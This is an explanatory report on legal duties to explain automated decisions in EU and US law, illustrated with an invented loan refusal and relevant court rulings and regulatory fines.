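# Standards for explaining automated decisions: what they require and whether they converge

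## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially influences. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to work out who qualifies for housing assistance or unemployment benefit. Explaining such a decision means telling someone with a reason to know why it came out as it did, or how the system behind it works. Laws increasingly require these explanations. The best-known rules are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and its AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. An older rule in United States credit law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Whether such rules are converging matters to lenders that operate in several countries, because they would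 prefer to write one explanation that satisfies all of them.

A decision can count as automated even if a human signs it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after reading an AI system's credit assessment. The employee formally makes the decision, but people tend to follow a computer's advice (automation bias), and an employee without the time or skill to judge the case afresh may simply accept the assessment.

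The duty to explain an automated decision normally falls on the deployer, the organisation that chose to use the system. Data protection law usually calls the deployer the controller. The developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider", built or supplied the system. When the two are separate companies, the deployer often has to explain design choices it did not make.

### An invented loan refusal

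Take an invented lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 500 + 0.04 × monthly income − 3 × debt ratio (in %) − 40 × missed payments + 5 × years at current address

The debt ratio compares what applicants owe with what they earn. In this hypothetical example, the lender approves anyone who scores 480 or more. One applicant, Ana, earns 2,000 a month, has a debt ratio of 35%, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for one year.

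| Part of the formula | Ana's figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 500 |
| Monthly income | 2,000 | +80 |
| Debt ratio | 35% | −105 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −80 |
| Years at address | 1 | +5 |
| **Score** | | **400** |

Ana falls 80 points short and the lender refuses her.

Her lender's formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough to read directly. Górski (2026) writes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that real lenders often prefer simple models too, because their staff find them easier to work with. But somebody still has to turn the formula into an explanation that a layperson can follow, because a list of model weights will probably mean nothing to them, as Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*.

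A large neural network has no short formula from which to explain a decision, so the deployer needs a post-hoc method, which explains a model after it is built without being part of it. Such a method might produce a feature attribution (how far each input moved the output from a chosen reference point) or a counterfactual explanation (what would have to differ for the decision to change). Gyevnar and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations can distort what caused the output. An explanation taken directly from the workings of a readable model avoids that risk.

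### The model, the score, the decision and the reasons

In Ana's case the model is the formula, the score is 400 and the decision is the refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) distinguishes the model from the decision. A model may classify somebody as likely to default, while the decision-making system uses that classification to grant or withhold credit. If a company ranks customers by their probability of buying multiplied by the likely size of the purchase, the order may differ from a ranking by probability alone, so explaining only the probability would not explain the company's ranking. Similarly, if Ana's lender lowered its cutoff from 480 to 400, she would get the loan even though the model and her score had not changed. A full explanation of her refusal therefore has to mention the cutoff of 480.

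The organisation's reasons for its rules, such as why missed payments count at all and why each counts for 40 points, are a separate matter. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) uses "explanation" for the main factors that led to a decision and "justification" for an account of why the decision is right. Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Saying "It was the lawful and safe thing to do" justifies the stop but doesn't describe the mechanism that produced it.

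Górski argues that under EU law, the right to an explanation should give people refused credit a legal justification as well as a technical account. He thinks technical accounts are often too complex to make the rationale clear and give consumers nothing to act on. His reading is demanding, and he opposes narrower interpretations. The table above illustrates his concern, because its arithmetic is complete and correct but doesn't establish whether a lender may fairly count a recent house move against an applicant.

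### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers why a model produced one particular output, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves across all cases. Ana's table of points is a local explanation, and the formula is a global one because it applies to every applicant.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) draws much the same distinction in legal terms, separating explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions". It also considers when each can be given. Before a credit decision, a lender can describe the kinds of data it uses, the purpose of the score and the likely consequences, such as a higher interest rate. It can tell an applicant only after the decision what her own score was, what data went into it and how much weight each item had. The paper allows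 one exception, which fits Ana's lender. If a company fully discloses a simple linear model, applicants can work out their own results in advance.

### Who needs the explanation, and what for

Ana is the obvious audience, and she mostly needs a local explanation. A human reviewer at the lender, asked to confirm or overturn the refusal, needs enough detail to disagree with the score. An auditor or a supervisory authority examines whether the model as a whole predicts reliably, works equally well for different groups, and measures the right thing.

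The burden of proof also depends on the audience. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that developers and deployers must show that a model is reliable, while a person who disputes a single decision must find the error herself. She cannot find some errors, and one of their examples is the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which costs may not capture well. An auditor might notice this problem, but a patient probably would not, even with a completely accurate explanation of her own score.

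What does the affected person want to do with an explanation? Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that it should help her to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result in future. For practical work it helps to single out a more basic use, the correction of errors, so that she may want to do any of the following:

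- **Correct an error.** If one of Ana's two missed payments belongs to somebody else, she can find that out only if the lender shows her the data it used. Her score should then have been 440, which is still a refusal.
- **Contest the decision.** Huang and Grote define contestability as having enough information to demand that the deployer revoke the decision. Ana might accept every figure and argue that time at an address is no fair measure of whether she will repay.
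- **Change the outcome next time.** The literature calls this recourse. It looks ahead, and it calls for advice that she can act on. She cannot undo a missed payment, but she may be able to pay down debt.

An explanation that suits one of these uses may not suit another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were optimistic that counterfactuals could help people understand a decision, contest it and seek recourse. In their example, an applicant learns that she was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000, which helps her plan her next application. Huang and Grote are more pessimistic about contesting, because they find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect faults in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. Their criticism seems right for a case like Ana's, since telling her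 the income she needed would not reveal that somebody else's missed payment is on her file.

### Law, guidance, standards and schemes

Rules about explanation differ in what they require and in whether they are legally binding. Binding law consists of statutes, EU regulations and the court rulings that interpret them. A company that breaks the GDPR, for example, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

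Regulators issue guidance on how they interpret the law and what they consider good practice. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) quotes an example from the Article 29 Working Party, formerly the joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities. It recommended telling people how an organisation built any profile it used about them, including the statistics behind it, and why the profile was relevant to the decision. Guidance is not binding in the way a statute is, and a regulator can withdraw it. The United States Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty to give reasons remained.

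Standardisation bodies produce technical standards, and organisations choose whether to adopt them. In the EU, once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the law the standard supports.

Industry schemes include seals, certificates and shared templates. One widely known template is the model card, a short document that describes how a model performs and which value judgements went into its design. The GDPR allows for voluntary seals and certification. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), thought that these, together with impact assessments and better design, might help people more than explanations on demand.

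### The early dispute over the GDPR

The first big argument about explanation arose because some parts of the GDPR are binding and others are not. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, and guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said the law would "effectively create" such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed, arguing that recitals help to interpret a law but cannot create duties. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the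 negotiators left it in the preamble, apparently on purpose. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 also go out before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and her colleagues concluded that people had only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic is a right to explanation, and that the information must at least enable people to exercise their other rights. Malgieri and Comandé likewise defended a right to "legibility", as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts. Edwards and Veale doubted that the right would be worth much even if it existed, and warned of a "transparency fallacy". The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument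 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which found a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15.

### What would count as convergence

Convergence means different legal regimes come to require the same thing. It needs to be judged on four levels, because regimes that agree on one level may differ on the next.

The trigger is the condition that creates the duty. Article 22 of the GDPR covers solely automated decisions, so if a loan officer seriously reconsidered Ana's file, the decision might fall outside that article. Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can also cover decisions that involve a human.

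Standards also specify what the deployer must tell the person. The GDPR requires information about "the logic involved", while the AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". United States credit law requires the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that counted most against the applicant. A single letter to Ana may or may not satisfy all three.

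The method is the technique that produces the explanation's content. Two laws could both require the main reasons and leave the choice of technique to the lender. The choice matters because different methods applied to the same data can produce very different explanations, as Gyevnar and colleagues note. Even with a formula as simple as Ana's, the top reason could be her debt ratio or her missed payments, depending on which applicants the lender compares her with.

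An explanation can be easy to read but false, or accurate but unreadable, so what a duty to explain requires in practice depends on how compliance is checked. Gyevnar and colleagues expect lay readers to need measures of trust and intelligibility, and developers to care more about objective correctness. In 2023 they described developing metrics that clearly show compliance with regulation as a new challenge. Two supervisors could enforce identically worded duties and still reach different conclusions if one asks whether the recipient understood the decision letter and the other reruns the model to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

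## Answering a request for an explanation under European Union law

Suppose Ana's lender operates in the European Union and she writes to ask why it refused her. The lender has to work out which law entitles her to an answer, what it must tell her and what it may withhold. Under the GDPR it has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, and it normally cannot charge her. She does not have to name the article she relies on.

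EU law contains several rights to an explanation, and more than one can apply to the same refusal. The table also includes a French rule because that rule lists the required content of an explanation in more detail than the EU laws do.

| Law | Decisions covered | Who must explain | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller | 25 May 2018 |
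| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The lender | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III | The deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
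| French administrative code | Decisions about individuals that public bodies base on an algorithm | The public body | 2017 |

### Decisions that the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to know that such a decision exists and what it means for them, and to receive meaningful information about its logic.

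If the lender's software rejects everyone below 480 and sends out the letters, Article 22 plainly covers Ana's refusal. An employee's signature does not necessarily change that, because under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision in such cases. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied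 information and that the lender made the decision.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time, so the score played a determining role. The Court worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender usually could not give one because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

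If Ana's lender had bought the score of 400 from an agency and refused nearly everyone below 480, the agency would owe her an explanation. If the lender's software turned the score into a refusal with no human involvement, the lender would owe her one too. The agency's duty is less clear if loan officers often approve people with low scores, because the Court did not say how often a lender must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. An agency therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores, which it may not be able to observe.

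### What the explanation must contain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to disclose no more.

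A federal court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The company provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

That court noticed a discrepancy. The information that CK had received showed her to have very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It appointed an expert, who thought that Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose at least the following:

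- the personal data that it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether her score was consistent with them.

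The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It first considered the word "meaningful", which corresponds to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR, "relevant" in the Romanian, and "significant" in the Spanish and Polish. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered Article 12, which requires communications to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. People cannot do that properly if they do not understand the reasons for the decision.

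The Court therefore concluded that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the company used. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the deployer, so a bank that uses a large neural network owes its customers the same kind of explanation as a bank that uses a points table.

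The ruling does not forbid a deployer from sharing a formula. The Court rejected the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", but Ana's formula has only five terms. Her lender could reasonably send it to her if the lender also explains in words how the formula led to 400 and why 400 was too low.

The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet could not satisfy the GDPR by describing a method that gave all the data equal weight if the assessment behind the refusal was produced another way. The Court said that the company had to explain the procedure behind the real result, including any difference between that result and the score it had sent to CK. The explanation must therefore be accurate by law, although the judgment gives no technical test of accuracy.

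### The hint about varying the data

One paragraph of the judgment has attracted developers of counterfactual explanations. For profiling like CK's, the Court of Justice of the EU said, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Ana's lender can work this out easily. She was 80 points short, so each of the following changes would have got her the loan if everything else had stayed the same:

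| Item | Ana's figure | Figure that would have brought her score to 480 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Debt ratio | 35% | 8.3% |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 |
| Years at current address | 1 | 17 |

Two smaller changes together would also have been enough. With an income of 3,000 and one missed payment instead of two, Ana would have scored 480.

This table alone would probably not be enough. It shows what would have changed the outcome, but not how the lender calculates a score, which "procedure and principles" seems to require. The Court said only that the Vienna court could accept such an explanation, and it was discussing one type of profiling. Lenders would be safer if they also listed the points that each item gained or lost, which is easy with a formula this short. This is much harder with a neural network, so the Court's remark is more useful to lenders that use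 one.

A list of variations would not show Ana whether the lender's data about her were correct, but the GDPR gives her a separate right to check them. The Court of Justice of the EU noted that this right comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves, and not from the part about logic. Ana's lender should therefore send her the record of both missed payments along with the explanation.

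### What the lender may withhold

Companies asked to explain a score often reply that the method is a trade secret. Austrian law used to support them by denying people, as a rule, access to their data where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU held in the same judgment that the GDPR rules out such a provision. A member state cannot decide all cases in advance, because someone has to weigh the interests in each one.

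A deployer that believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides whether the applicant may see all, part or none of it. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, so disclosure to them does not make the information public. Whatever the outcome, the applicant should still receive some information, according to the preamble to the GDPR.

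Ana's lender therefore has to consider each part of its answer separately. It can hardly claim secrecy for her income, her score or the fact that missed payments counted against her. It might have a case for withholding the exact weights if competitors could copy them, but it would have to argue this before the authority. The judgment does not say whether a deployer must approach the authority as soon as it withholds something or only once the applicant complains. A deployer that withholds anything would be wise to tell the applicant so and give a reason. The federal court in CK's case had faulted Dun & Bradstreet for failing to do even that.

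This arrangement also applies to the other people's scores that the expert wanted. CK has no automatic right to see them, but an authority or a court can examine them on her behalf and check whether the company's account of its method is true.

### Loans after 20 November 2026

Consumers applying for credit now have an easier route to an explanation. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit replaces a 2008 law, and member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It covers most personal loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" the automated processing of personal data. A lender can no longer avoid explaining a decision by showing that an employee seriously reconsidered the file. The processing does not have to involve AI, so a spreadsheet that adds up Ana's points would be enough.

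Under the directive, she can ask the lender for human intervention. As part of this, the lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The lender must also let her express her point of view and, if she asks, review both the assessment and the decision. The preamble mentions the main variables as part of the explanation.

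The reference to effects on the decision goes beyond the wording of the GDPR. If a loan officer considered Ana's score together with a bank statement, the lender has to explain what part the score played in the decision as well as how it calculated 400. The word "risks" is harder to interpret because the directive does not define it. It could mean the risk that the system makes mistakes or the risk that its use poses to the consumer. A lender might state, for instance, that the score relies on credit records that can contain errors.

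The lender must also give Ana some information without being asked. If it rejects her application, it must tell her without delay, and if it used automated processing, it must tell her that too, along with her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If the rejection is based on a credit database, the lender must tell her which database it searched, the result of the search and the categories of data it took into account. Ana would then know where the two missed payments are recorded.

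A directive works through national law. If Ana's country has not passed legislation to implement it, she cannot normally enforce Article 18(8) directly against a private lender. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The lender therefore needs to consult the national statute, which may be stricter on points that the directive leaves to member states.

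### Platform workers

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 gives similar rights to people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 11 covers any decision that an automated system takes "or supports", so here too the right applies even when a human is involved.

The platform must explain the decision without undue delay, orally or in writing, in plain language. It must also give the worker access to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision and has the training and authority to do so. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to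 send a precise and substantiated written reply.

These deadlines are much shorter than the GDPR's one month because a courier with a blocked account earns nothing while waiting. Article 10 of the directive goes further and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity. The covered systems include those that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or help to decide who receives public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

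Ana might not qualify under the AI Act, because the lender's formula might not count as an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If the lender's managers chose the weights in the formula, it is probably not AI under the Act. The lender has a weaker argument for excluding the formula if a machine-learning program derived the weights from past loans. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply in both cases.

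Article 86 is also a fallback, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. For most loan applicants, it therefore adds little to the Consumer Credit Directive. It matters more to, for example, a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after considering an AI ranking. Consumer credit and platform law do not cover that applicant, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the recruiter exercised real judgement.

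### Does the AI Act's delay reach Article 86?

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU had postponed a large part of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those sections contain most of the duties for high-risk systems, including documentation, instructions for deployers and human oversight. One reason the legislators gave for the delay was that technical standards were late.

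Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which deals with enforcement and remedies. The amending regulation changes Articles 77 and 95 but nothing between them, so Article 86 is unchanged, and the preamble repeats that the general date of application is 2 August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns clients not to assume a blanket postponement and advises them to check the date of each obligation. On that approach, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

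Two other provisions complicate this answer. Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, belongs to the postponed part, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. The argument is not conclusive, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring.

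The rule on existing systems, in Article 111(2), is a bigger obstacle. As amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Act counts deployers as operators. Any credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 entered service before December 2027. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore means that Article 86 does not apply to any such system until that date, or afterwards to any whose design stays much the same. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

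The delay does not apply to Article 86 directly, but it probably prevents anyone from relying on that article against a private company before 2 December 2027. The exemption covers "this Regulation" as a whole, apart from the ban on certain practices, and a court would need a good reason to read it as if it covered only Chapter III. The literal reading therefore looks stronger, although there is a case for a narrower one. The preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 describes the exemption as a way to give developers enough time and refers to certification and unchanged designs, whereas a deployer does not need to redesign anything to tell a person why it turned her down.

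Critics pointed to the wider problem before the law passed. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares (2026) that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might remain outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said that the timetable gave companies an incentive to market risky systems early. Job applicants need Article 86 most, and the exemption removes their right to an explanation where no other EU right replaces it.

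Even on the more generous reading, the right would be awkward to use at present. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has been postponed, so a rejected applicant may not know to ask for an explanation. The deployer may also lack the documentation it needs, because the developer does not yet have to supply it. The Act's list of fines for deployers omits Article 86, which leaves the penalty to national law. It may also be unclear where to complain. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only a handful of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision.

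A deployer could reasonably answer requests now as though Article 86 applied. It will often owe much the same information under another law, and explaining a system's role in one decision costs little compared with arguing about Article 111 in court.

### The French list

French law has required public bodies to explain algorithmic decisions since before the GDPR took effect. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, when a decision about an individual is based on an algorithm, it must include an explicit notice of this. The recipient can then ask for details, and Article R. 311-3-1-2 lists what the public body must provide in an intelligible form.

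Ana's lender is a private company and therefore outside the code. But suppose that a French public body offered loans using the same formula. It would have to tell her:

- **How, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision.** The score decided the matter, because the body refuses everyone below 480.
- **Which data it processed and where they came from.** It took her income from a payslip, for example, and her missed payments from a credit register.
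- **The parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to her situation.** Her debt ratio of 35% cost her 105 points, at 3 points for each percentage point.
- **The operations that the algorithm carried out.** It added and subtracted the points to reach 400 and compared the total with 480.

The list is close to what the expert in CK's case wanted and more specific than anything the Court of Justice has prescribed. Protected secrets remain exempt from disclosure. In June 2018, however, France's Constitutional Council ruled that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching such a secret. The Council also barred public bodies from relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules without the responsible body's control and approval, because that body must be able to explain in detail how the system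 treated the person.

Under the GDPR, a deployer chooses a model and then has to find a way to explain it. In France, a public body must be able to explain a model before using it to make fully automated decisions. A fully automated decision by a French public body is also void if it lacks the required notice.

### How courts and authorities have applied the rights

National courts and authorities were already ruling on explanations when the Court of Justice decided CK's case. Metikoš and Ausloos examined such rulings from across the EU in *The right to an explanation in practice* (2025). They group the disputes under three questions: how far the right extends, what the explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against competing interests such as trade secrets. They expect similar disputes over Article 86, because its wording leaves many of the same points unsettled.

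In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether decisions that a company said its staff had reviewed still counted as automated. Drivers had sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Under the ruling, the deployer has to prove that human review was more than symbolic, and it needs records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the system.

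Two German data protection authorities have fined companies that did not adequately explain automated refusals of credit cards. In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 over its refusal of a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income. When he asked why he had been rejected, the bank sent him general information about its scoring method and would not say what had counted against him. The authority held that the bank should have told him which data and factors led to the refusal in his case. In September 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected creditworthy card applicants and failed to give them adequate reasons. Both authorities expected a local explanation, Berlin's almost two years before the Court of Justice required one.

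The Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber on 21 August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which cooperated in the case, gives the amount as €824,990,000. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights association brought in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

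According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, with no human involvement. Blocked drivers could not earn, so the effect was significant enough for Article 22. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that automated systems were making these decisions, according to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*. Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), and has said it will appeal.

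The Uber fine shows how expensive it can be to misjudge whether a decision is automated. It gives less guidance on how to write a good explanation, because Uber's main offence was automating the decisions at all. The much smaller Berlin fine is the more useful precedent for a lender drafting a reply to Ana.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the same package that delayed the AI Act. The amendments would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company can rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have taken the decision. This would settle a doubt for lenders, since a loan officer could almost always have assessed an application by hand. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition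 with limited exceptions. Another change would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

The member states seem less keen on the rewrite. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) reported that a compromise text circulating in the Council had apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their common position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council will take this position into negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. Until they agree on a text and it takes effect, Ana's lender has to answer her under the present Articles 15 and 22.

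## Giving reasons for a refusal under United States law

If Ana's lender were in the United States, it would have to give her its reasons for refusing her, even if an employee had assessed her application with pen and paper. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has required reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. Congress wanted to make discrimination harder to hide and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time. The duty arises from the refusal itself, so nobody has to work out whether a human really made the decision.

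Outside credit, federal law rarely requires anyone to explain a refusal. Colorado and California have adopted broader rules for automated decisions, and businesses must comply with both from 1 January 2027.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. The written notice of a refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender leaves the reasons out, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply.

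The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under the regulation, it cannot just say that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Both statements would be true of Ana and of everyone else the lender turned down, and they would give her nothing to check or change.

An official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender cannot omit a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against him, the notice must include it. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. If a lender sends a borderline score to a loan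 officer who then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

The commentary requires much less detail than EU law does. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Ana's lender could write only "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". It would not have to tell her that she lost 105 points because of her debt ratio, or that she scored 400 and needed 480. Those two phrases would almost certainly fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied.

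Both phrases come from a sample form in the regulation's appendix, which lists about two dozen common reasons with a box beside each. Under the appendix, ticking the closest box is not enough if a lender's actual reasons are not listed. The form has a suitable entry for each item in the formula Ana's lender uses, but a lender whose model relies on shopping habits would have to write its own reasons in the space marked "other".

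### Picking the reasons from a score

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for deciding which factors were the principal ones. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

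A comparison is necessary because the raw points can mislead. Ana lost 105 points for her debt ratio, but most applicants have some debt and lose points for it too. The size of her loss compared with theirs matters more. The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, so two letters about the same refusal could lawfully give different main reasons.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, as in Ana's table. The inputs to a neural network interact, so none has its own points. The lender must therefore choose how to divide the output among the inputs before ranking them. The commentary does not explain how to judge whether the results are "substantially similar".

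### Credit reports and key factors

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds further duties when a lender bases a refusal wholly or partly on a report from a credit agency. Suppose that Ana's lender learned of her two missed payments from such a report. The lender must name the agency and tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute any errors. If she found from the report that one of the missed payments was somebody else's and disputed it, the agency would normally have 30 days to investigate.

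If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it. The lender can list up to four factors, in order of importance, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is a key factor.

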